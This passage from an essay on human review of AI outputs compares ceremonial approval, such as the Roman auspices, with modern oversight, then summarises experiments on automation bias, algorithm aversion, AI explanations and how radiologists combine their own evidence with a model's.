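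Cicero was an augur, one of the priests responsible for the rules of the auspices, and he thought the auspices had become "mere ghosts of auspices". In *On Divination* (translated by W. A. Falconer, 1923), he describes an official asking his assistant to say when there is silence, meaning that nothing spoils the ritual. The assistant immediately says there is, without looking up or around. The official then asks him to say when the chickens begin to eat, and he answers that they are eating. Cicero did not think that a hungry, caged bird dropping some of its food was evidence of Jupiter's will.

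Some Romans also took care not to receive bad omens. Marcus Marcellus, a general and augur who was consul five times, said he travelled in a closed litter when he didn't want the auspices to interfere with his plans. Cicero nevertheless wanted to keep the auspices, out of respect for popular opinion and because they were useful to the state. He even thought two consuls who had set sail against the auspices deserved to die.

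Publius Claudius's chickens refused to eat before a sea battle in 249 BC. He had them thrown overboard, saying they could drink instead, and then lost his fleet. In 217 BC, a chicken-keeper advised Gaius Flaminius to postpone a battle. Flaminius mocked the idea that a general could act only when the chickens were hungry, ignored the advice, and lost his army and his life.

These stories show that the birds sometimes gave an unwelcome answer, so the auspices were not always a formality, but the stories are poor evidence that the birds were right. Cicero points out that Paulus obeyed the auspices a year after Flaminius's death and was killed with his army at Cannae. Flaminius had won a battle in 223 BC after leaving unopened a letter from the Senate recalling him because of faulty auspices. Berthelet (2024), in *Deos spernere*, a study of Roman contempt for the auspices, quotes the historian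 John Scheid on how such stories arose. Romans usually looked for a religious offence after a disaster, and an offence not followed by a disaster might have no consequences.

A false report could also count as valid. Livy's history of Rome, *Ab urbe condita* (translated by Canon Roberts, 1912), describes a battle against the Samnites in 293 BC. The Roman soldiers were eager to fight, but the chickens refused to eat. The keeper, who shared the soldiers' excitement, told the consul, Papirius, that the birds had eaten greedily. Papirius announced that the omens were excellent and prepared to attack.

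The keepers then argued about what had happened, and the consul's nephew looked into it and warned him. Papirius thanked him and told him not to worry. He said that a man who made a false report brought the gods' anger on himself, but that Papirius had received formal notice of a favourable omen. He had the keeper placed in front of the fighting line, where a stray javelin killed him before the battle began. Papirius declared that the guilty man had been punished, and the army attacked.

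Historians disagree about how safe Papirius thought he was. Jerzy Linderski, whom Berthelet quotes, says an assistant's report was valid under Roman religious law even if the assistant had made it up. Lindsay Driediger-Murphy thinks Papirius's delight at later good signs shows that he needed reassurance. Berthelet concludes that the report was valid but didn't bind Jupiter, so Papirius was taking a risk. In the *Discourses*, Machiavelli admires his skill in going ahead without his army noticing any neglect of religion. Livy wrote more than 250 years after the battle, so his account is better evidence of Roman ideas about approval than of what Papirius said.

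In Livy's story, Papirius learned that the keeper's formal report was false while he could still have called off the attack. The report still let him proceed and made the keeper responsible for the lie. A manager who is warned about a model's output could use a reviewer's recorded approval in the same way.

### Ceremony in modern organisations

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because outsiders expect them. Such a structure can win an organisation trust and money whether or not it helps with the work. To protect that trust, the organisation may separate the structure from its daily work and avoid inspecting either too closely. For example, a school might check its teachers' certificates carefully but rarely watch them teach.

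This theory predicts that an organisation that keeps reviewers mainly for appearance will be slow to test them, because it already has the trust it wanted and a test could show that the reviewers miss most errors. Some organisations keep a reviewer only because a law requires one, and they have equally little reason to find out how well the review works.

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power described a similar problem with outside inspection. Auditors in Britain were increasingly examining organisations' systems of control instead of the work those systems were supposed to control. Such an auditor could confirm that a named official had approved every one of a model's outputs, but not check whether the outputs were right. The public would then have assurances from both the official and the auditor, though possibly neither had looked at a case.

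When something goes wrong, the person who approved the decision is easy to find. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator who takes the blame to a car's crumple zone, the part that absorbs the force of a crash. That operator may have had little control over the system.

One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no gauge that directly measured the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which had started automatically. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

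The operators made the accident worse with their override, which shut off the pumps. But the designers had left out the gauge the operators needed, and managers had neglected a filter that kept clogging. Newspaper headlines still blamed human error. A presidential commission found problems throughout the system but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish's argument is about how people divided the blame, and her evidence comes mostly from press coverage and official statements.

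Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, whose mistake was to intervene, a reviewer who ratifies goes wrong by failing to step in. But both may take the blame for decisions that depended on information someone else chose to give them. A reviewer who has two minutes and sees only a score may be unable to detect an error, but the record will still show that the reviewer approved the prediction.

Diviners therefore make decisions acceptable by moving responsibility away from people, while reviewers do so by taking it on. In a village, people know who would gain from an accusation, so a diviner reassures them by showing that no interested person chose the answer. A model's score already seems to come from nobody in particular, and people may want someone who will answer for it. Papirius did both, since he attributed the decision to fight to the gods and left the keeper to answer for the false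 report.

### Is acceptance worth having?

Legitimation can be a good reason to keep a reviewer who never corrects an error. Suppose a city can afford to inspect 100 homes for dangerous wiring, and a model ranks all the homes by risk. The homes ranked 100th and 101st may have almost the same score, so either is about as reasonable a choice. If the owners accept the choice because an official approved it, the city avoids a long dispute and loses almost nothing in accuracy. Leeson's quarrelling neighbours also gained more from settling their dispute than from any particular answer.

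A named official also gives people someone to appeal to, but the appeal is of very little use if the official can only repeat the score. The accused Shona woman, by contrast, could demand a second diviner, who might clear her. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), which reviews research on how people judge algorithms, suggests that human oversight alone may not make a decision seem fairer. It holds that people also need a meaningful way to challenge the result. A ceremonial review may therefore fail even to make decisions acceptable.

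If a reviewer's approval makes people more willing to accept decisions, it can hide errors, because people who accept a wrong decision don't complain about it. Suppose a model makes 100 wrong decisions and the reviewer approves them all. If 20 of the people affected would have appealed against a purely automatic decision, but only 10 appeal after the reviewer approves it, the approval has hidden 10 errors. The organisation will see fewer complaints and may conclude that the review is working.

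Legitimation is therefore easiest to defend for close calls and hardest to defend for questions of fact. In Michigan, whether a claimant had committed fraud was a question of fact, and human review still let many false accusations through. A claimant who trusted the official's approval and didn't appeal could lose wages despite having committed no fraud.

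## Do reviewers catch a model's errors in experiments?

In recent experiments, people caught many of the errors that researchers had planted and missed many others. Because researchers plant the errors, they know which outputs are wrong, while organisations often can't tell which of their approved decisions were wrong. Researchers can also show different people the same wrong output and change one thing, such as whether it seems to come from a colleague or a computer.

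Early research often concerned aircraft cockpits. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students do a simulated flight task, some with a computer that monitored the flight and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. Students who had it did worse at monitoring than those with only the instruments. They missed events that the computer didn't announce, and they followed its wrong recommendations even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that automation bias overlaps with complacency, or watching a system too loosely, and that both come partly from how people divide their attention. They found that experts were prone to both. Romeo and Conti report in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025) that researchers still disagree about whether these are two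 problems or one.

### The same mistake from a colleague and from an AI

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether professionals treat an AI's mistakes differently from a person's by asking 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a mark. Each teacher saw one piece of student work in a suitable subject, a list showing which of its five answers were correct, and a mark of 5 out of 10. The mark was either too harsh, because four answers were correct and the work deserved 8, or too lenient, because only one was correct and the work deserved 2. The researchers chose at random whether to say that the mark came from a colleague or an algorithmic grading system.

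The teachers then gave their own marks, and the researchers measured how far these were from the deserved mark. A teacher who left the 5 alone would be 3 points away. The average distances were:

| | Mark labelled as a colleague's | Mark labelled as an AI's |
|---|---|---|
| **Too harsh** (5 instead of 8) | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| **Too lenient** (5 instead of 2) | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

Teachers corrected harsh errors less under the AI label than under the colleague's label. After adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds and locations, the researchers estimated the difference at 0.30 points, or 22% of the average distance under the colleague's label. Without adjustment, it was about 14%. The label made no significant difference for lenient marks, but that estimate is imprecise, since the AI label could plausibly have reduced the distance by as much as 0.63 points or increased it by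 as much as 0.41.

Teachers were still 1.4 points out when they thought a colleague had given the harsh mark, so most of the error they left in place had nothing to do with AI. They also left more of the lenient error than of the harsh one, whether they thought the mark came from AI or a colleague. No group marked the work without a suggested mark, so the experiment can't show how much of the remaining difference came from the suggestion. Some teachers may mark differently from the researchers, who gave two points for each correct answer.

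The researchers think teachers deferred to the harsh AI because its strictness made it seem competent. After marking, the teachers rated the supposed grader on qualities such as ability, fairness and responsibility. In the harsh version, perceived ability statistically accounted for 73% of the label's effect, and perceived responsibility for 47%. The researchers estimated these shares separately, so they overlap. In the lenient version, teachers rated the AI well below a colleague and also made larger corrections.

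This explanation is only suggestive. Teachers rated the grader's ability after the marking, so they may have called it able because they had already accepted its mark. The paper also attributes the effect to the AI's higher perceived ability, yet reports that teachers rated human graders as more able in both versions, though by less in the harsh one. That smaller gap might explain why teachers deferred more to the AI's harsh marks than to its lenient ones, but not why they deferred more to the AI than to a colleague.

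*Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) describes the same puzzle. Teachers rated the AI as less fair, less competent and less accountable than a colleague, and most didn't want to use it, but Megalokonomou told Dolan that distrust "didn't make them more vigilant."

The AI label had a clear effect on harsh marks among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or were confident with technology. It had little or no detectable effect among teachers who were older, had only a first degree, taught science or mathematics, or were less confident with technology. The researchers warn against overinterpreting these differences because some of the estimates overlap.

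Teachers could easily work out the right mark from the list of correct answers, so when they left the error in place, it wasn't for lack of information. But they marked a single exercise in a survey, and no student's grade depended on it.

### Checking figures against a table

Many reviewers check a model's output against a document. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested 2,784 people in the United States on a similar task, recruiting them through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and the person had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, which let them control the errors.

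The researchers randomly varied three things. The first three figures were either all right or all wrong. Half of the participants had to type the correct figure whenever they rejected one, while the others only had to click "incorrect". Half could earn a £0.75 bonus by finishing among the most accurate 10%. The researchers measured performance on the other seven tables, where four figures were wrong and three were right.

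Participants judged about two thirds of those seven figures correctly. Rejecting every figure would have scored 57%, and accepting every figure would have scored 43%. The tables therefore helped participants, but only a little.

How many errors the reviewers caught depended heavily on the type. They caught 82% of slips such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of the errors they could spot only by applying the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, even though those rules were at the bottom of every screen.

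People who had to type a correction missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for people who only had to click, but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics. The abstract of the published version (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) mentions the missed errors but not the lower number of mistaken rejections, so it makes the requirement sound more harmful than it was.

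The UK Home Office creates a similar imbalance by requiring officials to explain only their rejections of the tool's recommendations. If officials respond as Beck's participants did, they will reject fewer recommendations. Whether that makes their decisions worse depends on how often the tool is right.

Suppose an extra step lowers the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct from 50% to 30%, and lowers the share of right outputs that they override from 20% to 10%. Final accuracy then changes as follows:

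| | Without the extra step | With the extra step | Approving everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model right 60% of the time** | 68% | 66% | 60% |
| **Model right 80% of the time** | 74% | 78% | 80% |

The same change in behaviour makes decisions slightly worse with the weaker model and better with the stronger one. With or without this change, these reviewers make decisions worse than the stronger model's own outputs, because they override more right outputs than wrong ones.

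The quality of the first three figures made no difference to how people treated the rest. This is surprising, because a 2022 study by Nourani and colleagues found that first impressions mattered. Romeo and Conti report that people in that study who saw the system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated it. Three tables may have been too few to leave a lasting impression, or Beck's participants may have judged each figure separately.

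The bonus made no difference either. It was small, and because only the top 10% received it, many people may have thought it was out of reach. It also couldn't help anyone who didn't understand the rules.

Payment did help in another set of experiments. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave 3,132 people difficult questions that they could decline to answer, and arranged for the AI's advice to be wrong. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) reports that access to the AI cut "I don't know" responses from 44% to 3% and correct answers from 27% to 9%. When the researchers rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones, people followed the AI less, answered more accurately and declined more often, though they still declined far less often than people without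 the AI. Unlike Beck's bonus, the penalty gave people a reason to admit they didn't know.

The best predictor of performance in Beck's experiment was people's existing attitude to AI and automation, which 1,230 of the participants had reported in a survey a week before the task. The more sceptical participants rejected more correct figures but missed fewer errors, and they were more accurate overall. However, more than half of the figures were wrong, which favoured anyone inclined to reject them. With a model that is usually right, the same inclination could make a reviewer less accurate.

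Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without the AI's figures, so they can't tell whether the suggestions helped or hurt. They also note that ten tables may be too few for the effort of typing corrections to have its full effect.

### When the AI gives reasons

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested whether reviewers spot more bad AI recommendations when they see the reasons for them. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, 228 evaluators screened 48 real global health applications to MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose, and made 3,002 decisions in all. The evaluators worked with no AI, with a bare recommendation to pass or fail the proposal, or with a recommendation and written reasons.

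An earlier paper on the experiment, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), reports that the recommendations came from the language model GPT-4. The evaluators were 72 experts connected with MIT Solve and 156 community volunteers. The researchers randomly assigned each evaluator to two of the three conditions.

Evaluators with AI assistance were 19% more likely than those without it to make the decision the AI recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. They were also 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal. Written reasons from the AI raised agreement further, but only when it had failed a proposal on subjective criteria, which call for personal judgment. Evaluators followed the AI 12 points more often on those criteria when it gave reasons. The reasons made no significant difference on objective criteria, which concern measurable facts.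 The results were similar for experts and volunteers.

The difference between the criteria suggests why reasons raised agreement. Evaluators can check a factual claim against the application, so the written reason adds little. They can't check a claim that a proposal lacks originality in the same way, so they relied on how persuasive the reasons were and whether they were consistent across criteria. But a language model can also write persuasive, consistent reasons for a bad recommendation. The reasons are more text that fits the recommendation, and they don't record how the model arrived at it. Garfinkel's students had to invent reasons for their adviser's random answers, while the model supplied these evaluators with reasons.

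The researchers also tracked mouse clicks. When the AI recommended failing a proposal on objective grounds, evaluators who clicked more on the recommendation were more likely to override it, particularly if the AI gave reasons. Looking more closely may have caused their disagreement or resulted from it.

In the 2025 conference paper, evaluators made better decisions in both AI conditions than without AI. Higher agreement with the AI was therefore partly good, since its recommendations were often better than the decisions evaluators would have made alone. Adding reasons to the recommendations didn't improve decisions further, and there were signs that it led evaluators to reject more of the unconventional proposals with high potential.

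A newer version of the study is less favourable to giving reasons. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with reasons did not. With reasons, evaluators rejected substantially more proposals that an expert panel would have advanced. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's account of the same version, puts agreement with the AI at 54% for evaluators who hadn't seen its recommendations and about 75% for those who had, with or without reasons. If these figures are right, the reasons changed which recommendations people followed more than how many they followed, so a manager couldn't detect the change from the agreement rate alone.

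According to Okoone, "better" here means closer to the verdicts of four experts. Nobody knows which proposals would have succeeded, and the experts could also be wrong about an unusual idea.

Evidence from another experiment is weaker than it first appeared. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes work by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues, in which people recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors when it gave a fluent explanation and 37.5% when it gave only its estimated probability of being right. The researchers first called this a "persuasion paradox". In an August 2026 revision, they reported that the differences in error recovery among the four types of support they tested were not statistically significant, and concluded that no single type works best everywhere.

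Romeo and Conti, reviewing the wider literature, similarly conclude that explanations can make a system more acceptable to its users but often don't make decisions more accurate. Complex explanations can overload people, and very simple ones can encourage misplaced trust. In one experiment they cover, offering several types of explanation did not significantly help people detect wrong recommendations.

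Explanations can make it harder to tell whether a reviewer judged a prediction or only ratified it, because a reviewer who is asked to justify an approval can repeat the reasons in the explanation without having checked any of them.

### How general is automation bias?

Romeo and Conti's review covers 35 studies published between 2015 and April 2025, with 19,774 participants in all. Healthcare was the most common setting, with 11 studies, and other settings included national security, finance, public administration and recruitment. Researchers most often measured automation bias by how frequently people agreed with wrong recommendations.

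A model's errors can greatly reduce reviewers' accuracy. In a 2018 study by Bond and colleagues, 30 physicians interpreted electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, sometimes with an automated diagnosis. When the diagnosis was wrong, the accuracy of physicians training in cardiology fell from 85% to 42%, and that of the other physicians fell from 86% to 27%. Radiologists in other studies also became much less accurate when the AI was wrong.

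Expertise was the most consistent protection against accepting a model's errors, but it was far from complete. In a study of 210 nurses and physicians who assessed wounds, those with better diagnostic skills or training in wound care were less likely to accept the AI's false recommendations. Confidence was less useful, since among the physicians reading electrocardiograms it predicted accuracy only for those training in cardiology.

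The review can't show how often automation bias occurs in general, because Romeo and Conti searched for studies about it and excluded those on other subjects. The studies also differed too much in their tasks and measures to provide a typical effect size.

Three of the experiments found no automation bias. In one, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) compared advice from an algorithm with the same advice from a human expert and found that people followed both about equally. Bond's team instead compared wrong advice with no advice. These results can all be true if people give too much weight to any confident suggestion, whoever makes it. The Greek teachers did much the same. They left a large part of the harsh error in place when it was labelled as a colleague's, and somewhat more when it was labelled as the AI's.

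The comparison with no advice is usually more useful to an organisation deciding whether to rely on a review step, because a reviewer who defers to a wrong score lets the error through even if they would have deferred just as readily to a colleague.

### Rejecting good advice

People also reject correct advice. One of the figures in Beck's experiment came from a report by the technology company BlackBerry and was correct, but recognising this required knowing about two ways of measuring emissions from purchased electricity. 79% of participants wrongly rejected the figure, many of them probably because they read the table carefully but didn't understand it.

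Researchers call a general reluctance to use algorithms *algorithm aversion*. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed in 2015 that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperforms people. A reviewer who remembers one serious error by a model may therefore override many of its later correct outputs.

Knowledge of AI seems to affect both kinds of mistake. In a 2024 study by Horowitz and Kahn, which Romeo and Conti review, people who knew very little about AI tended to reject its advice, people with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and those who knew the most had the best balance. A short course could therefore move some reviewers from rejecting advice to relying on it too much, although the study compared different people rather than following the same people as they learned.

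Some experiments can't detect this kind of mistake because all the advice in them is wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues used only wrong advice in their questions, and Goulas and colleagues gave every teacher a wrong mark. Someone who distrusted all advice would do well in such a test but would review a good model poorly. The screening experiment shows that ignoring advice can lead to worse decisions, since the evaluators who worked without AI decided less well than those who saw only a recommendation.

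### Following advice that fits a stereotype

*Selective adherence* means following advice when it agrees with what a person already believes and setting it aside when it doesn't. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found an example in the Netherlands, where participants decided whether to renew teachers' contracts after seeing an algorithm's score for each teacher's predicted performance. When the score was low, participants were more likely to end the contract of a teacher with a Moroccan-sounding name than that of a teacher with a Dutch-sounding name and a similar score.

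Participants did much the same when the advice came from a human expert, so the algorithm was not the cause of the bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc then repeated the experiment with civil servants and did not find selective adherence. They ran it shortly after a national scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused many families of childcare benefit fraud, and they suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. The civil servants may also have behaved that way without the scandal.

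A reviewer who adheres selectively does reject some outputs, so selective adherence differs from ratification, but it could easily be mistaken for careful review. Suppose a model wrongly recommends ending 20 teachers' contracts, 10 of them held by minority teachers. A reviewer who approves the recommendation for all 10 minority teachers and rejects it for 5 of the others has overturned a quarter of the recommendations, and every override was correct. The record would look reassuring unless someone compared the two groups.

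Wilson, Sim and colleagues got a different result in a related experiment, in which 528 people chose job candidates for 16 occupations with help from a simulated AI that favoured candidates of certain races. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that participants showed little bias when they chose without suggestions, but followed a severely biased AI's picks around 90% of the time. Unlike the Dutch participants, whose own bias determined when they followed the advice, these participants adopted a bias they had barely shown on their own.

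Risk scores in criminal justice can have a similar effect. In a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, participants read pretrial case files with or without an algorithm's score. In some conditions, the score widened the racial disparity in their decisions, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Human review meant to protect people from a biased model can therefore pass on the model's bias, add the reviewer's own, or both.

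### Trained staff over months

The percentages in these experiments are poor predictors of how many errors an organisation's reviewers will catch, because the researchers chose how many errors to include and how hard they were to see. Four wrong figures in seven is far more than most reviewers would encounter. The comparisons between groups are more informative. The Greek experiment, for example, gives good evidence that an AI label can make teachers leave more of a harsh error in place, though it can't show how much they leave in place at school.

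Many participants were also not doing their own jobs. Beck's participants were online workers with no special knowledge of emissions reports, and the researchers warn that experts or students might behave differently. The Greek teachers were professionals, but at school they would know the student and might have thirty more papers to mark that evening. Several commented that a fair mark can depend on illness or a learning difficulty, which the exercise left out. Goulas and colleagues think the ambiguity and time pressure of real marking could lead teachers either to rely on an AI more or to judge for themselves.

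The experiments were also short. Beck's participants checked ten tables, and the evaluators at MIT Solve made about 13 decisions each on average. Allegheny County's call screeners can use their tool for years and may learn where it tends to fail, which could help explain why they didn't simply follow its faulty scores. But staff may also grow tired over time, or stop looking for errors because errors are rare.

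Romeo and Conti describe evidence that experts adjust their trust in an AI system as they gain experience with it, but also that people carry trust over from one system to the next. A reviewer who has worked with a good model for months could therefore trust its replacement too much. To test this, researchers would have to follow the same reviewers through the change and plant errors in the predictions before and after it.

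## Does the reviewer know anything the model does not?

The Greek teachers had a list of the correct answers, and Beck's participants had the table each figure came from. Reviewers outside an experiment rarely receive the right answer along with the case. They can improve on a good model only if they have information or skill that the model lacks and use it in the cases where the model is wrong.

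*Contextual information* consists of facts about a case that the reviewer has and the model does not. In Allegheny County, for example, a call screener hears the caller's account of what happened, while the screening tool works from administrative records. A reviewer with the same information as the model may also interpret it better.

A reviewer needs strong evidence to justify overriding an accurate model. Suppose a model is right in 95% of yes-or-no cases and gives no sign of which outputs are doubtful. The odds that any given output is right are then 19 to 1. An override is more likely to be right than wrong only if the reviewer has noticed something that is more than 19 times as likely to appear when the model is wrong as when it is right. A hunch that is only twice as likely to occur when the model is wrong raises the chance of an error from 5% to about 10%, so the reviewer should still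 accept the output.

### X-rays with and without the patient's history

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested separately how much a patient's clinical history and an AI's predictions help radiologists read chest X-rays. They had 227 professional radiologists read X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. Each X-ray came alone, with the history, with the predictions, or with both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, a model called CheXpert, estimated the probability of each disease from the X-ray alone.

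A patient's history can help explain an ambiguous image. A cloudy patch on an X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has a persistent cough, the patch is probably pus from pneumonia, but cancer becomes more likely if there is no cough.

The radiologists estimated how likely each patient was to have two broad kinds of abnormality. The researchers compared these estimates with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test. Having the patient's history brought the radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the specialists' opinion. The AI's predictions made no significant difference on average.

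The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and its predictions moved their estimates 18% closer to its own. The researchers calculated that the best possible combination of a radiologist's estimate and the AI's would be more accurate than 86% of the radiologists. The radiologists therefore had something to add to the AI, but they lost most of the potential gain when they combined the estimates themselves.

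The benefit of the history was small, and the comparison may overstate it. The five specialists also read the history, so the history may have brought the radiologists closer to the specialists' opinion partly because both groups were reacting to the same notes.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The average effect of the AI's predictions combined gains and losses. The predictions helped radiologists when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, but made them less accurate when the AI was uncertain or when the radiologist, working alone, had been confident that nothing was wrong. More information should never hurt someone who uses it correctly, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for the mistakes that would explain the pattern.

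They found two. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own, and they treated it as independent of what they had already seen, although both came largely from the same X-ray. The equation that best fitted their behaviour was roughly:

log odds with the AI = 0.26 × (evidence from the AI) + 0.88 × (log odds without the AI)

The odds are the probability that the disease is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The "evidence from the AI" is the logarithm of the factor by which its prediction would change the odds for someone who knew only how common the disease was. An ideal reader would give both terms a weight of 1 but count only the part of the AI's evidence that was new.

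Suppose 20% of patients have a disease, and a radiologist notices a shadow that raises the probability to 50%. The AI's prediction is also 50%, based on the same shadow and nothing else. The radiologist should stay at 50%, because the AI's prediction adds no new information. A radiologist who treated the prediction as independent evidence and gave it full weight would go up to 80%. With the weights in the equation, the radiologist goes up to about 59%.

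Giving the AI too little weight wastes some of its information but doesn't by itself make decisions worse. Decisions can get worse when reviewers count evidence twice because both they and the AI used it. This also explains how people can underuse an AI and still adopt its errors, as they do in automation bias. The radiologists changed their assessments too little when the AI's prediction added new information, and they still changed them when it added none.

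*AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) found both mistakes among 372 primary care physicians in Denmark. The physicians judged written cases of possible urinary tract infection before and after receiving a test result. The researchers presented equally accurate results as either AI predictions or readings from a dipstick, a common urine test. Physicians changed their estimates 41% less when the result came from the AI, and about a third of them largely ignored it. When physicians saw both the AI's result and another that repeated the same information, they again counted that information twice.

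Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a hospital should usually give a case either to the AI or to a radiologist, and seldom to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. Where the AI's confident predictions improved the radiologists' estimates, the AI alone did better still. For one of the two abnormalities, they worked out who should decide each case as the harm of missing a disease is given more weight. When that weight is very high, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the prediction.

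This conclusion depends on the radiologists continuing to make the same mistakes. They had seen 50 examples of the AI's output before starting, but they had not worked with it for months or learned which of its predictions proved right. If they combined the evidence correctly, the best arrangement would assign many more cases to radiologists with AI assistance.

An organisation can also make it easier to distinguish the reviewer's information from the model's. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, describes an agency that deliberately gave its algorithm only a family's history and left the current concerns to its workers. The paper suggests that this choice may have helped the workers and the algorithm do well together. A worker who knows that the algorithm didn't have the latest report can treat that report as new evidence. But withholding data from a model helps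 only if the model remains accurate without it.

### When a better model doesn't improve the finished work

Radiologists could at least add the patient's history. People who use a language model for office work may have less to add as the model gets better. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) had more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers do short professional tasks, such as evaluating a vendor's contract. He randomly assigned them either no AI or one of 13 language models. Experienced professionals graded the results out of 7.

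On tasks that involved only analysis and writing, people without AI averaged 3.5. The models' own answers improved by about half a point for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them, and the best averaged more than 6. People working with a model scored about 4.3, whichever model they had. They improved on the answers of the weaker models, which scored between 3.3 and 3.7 alone, but their work with the strongest model was well below what it produced alone.

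Merali concludes that people made the best models' answers worse. That is possible, but he compared average grades and did not follow individual answers through editing. Some participants may never have received an answer worth a grade of 6, because they asked the chatbot for help with only part of the task or described it badly. A grade of 5 or more doubled their pay, so they had good reason to submit the best answer they could get. In either case, they did not recognise the model's abilities well enough to take advantage of them.

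Merali's participants were producing work, not approving it, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about review. Its result does fit a wider pattern. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments, most of them with older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. The new analysis covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the old one. The table gives the average difference in performance in standard deviations:

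| People working with AI, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Whichever did better alone, people or AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI helped people, but on average an organisation would have got better results by giving the task to people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better at it. The change from −0.23 to −0.35 doesn't show that the problem is getting worse, because the newer estimate's uncertainty range includes the older estimate. Few of the new experiments measured the AI alone, so the second row uses only 171 of the 1,955 results. The comparison is also demanding, because if people and the AI are about equally good, chance will make one of them look better in any given experiment, and the combination has to beat that one's score.

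The 2024 analysis somewhat supports the idea that a reviewer needs something to add. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing AI, reports that people and AI working together outperformed either alone when the people had been better than the AI, and usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI had been better. Working together also tended to reduce performance on decisions and improve it on creating content. Most review steps concern decisions, and organisations often adopt a model because it is more accurate than their staff.

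Reviewers may be able to learn what they can add to a model's predictions. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of the 2024 data, found better results in experiments that gave people explanations and told them how their decisions had turned out. The re-analysis compared different experiments, so some other difference between them may explain the better results.

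### Two reviewers with the same agreement rate

An organisation can't tell from the agreement rate whether its own reviewers add anything, so it needs other measures. Suppose a model decides 1,000 yes-or-no cases and gets 50 wrong. Two reviewers each override 60 of its outputs. The first usually notices when something is wrong, while the second overrides at random:

| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
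|---|---|---|
| **Errors corrected** | 40 | 3 |
| **Right answers spoiled** | 20 | 57 |
| **Errors left at the end** | 30 | 104 |
| **Agreement rate** | 94% | 94% |

The random reviewer corrects 3 errors because 5% of any 60 outputs will be wrong on average.

If a manager can find out which decisions were right, the simplest measure is the share of overrides that were correct. That share is 67% for the careful reviewer and 5% for the random one.

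That share measures whether the reviewer's decisions helped, not whether the reviewer knew anything the model did not. A reviewer who overrides too often may still have noticed facts that would improve the decisions if the organisation used them differently.

### Swapping decisions between identical cases

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test for this kind of added knowledge. It compares cases that look the same to a model but that people decided differently:

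1. Pair up cases that have the same recorded facts, or facts as similar as possible.
2. Count the errors in the human decisions.
3. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two human decisions, and count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times.

If the people making the decisions knew nothing beyond the recorded facts, chance would determine which case in a pair got which decision, and swapping the two decisions would make no difference on average. If swapping nearly always produces more errors, they must have been using other information. Statistically, the test checks whether the human decision is independent of the outcome, given the recorded facts.

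Alur and colleagues applied it to 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors can estimate the danger with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine facts such as pulse and blood pressure. A physician can also ask whether the patient takes blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse, but the score leaves this out.

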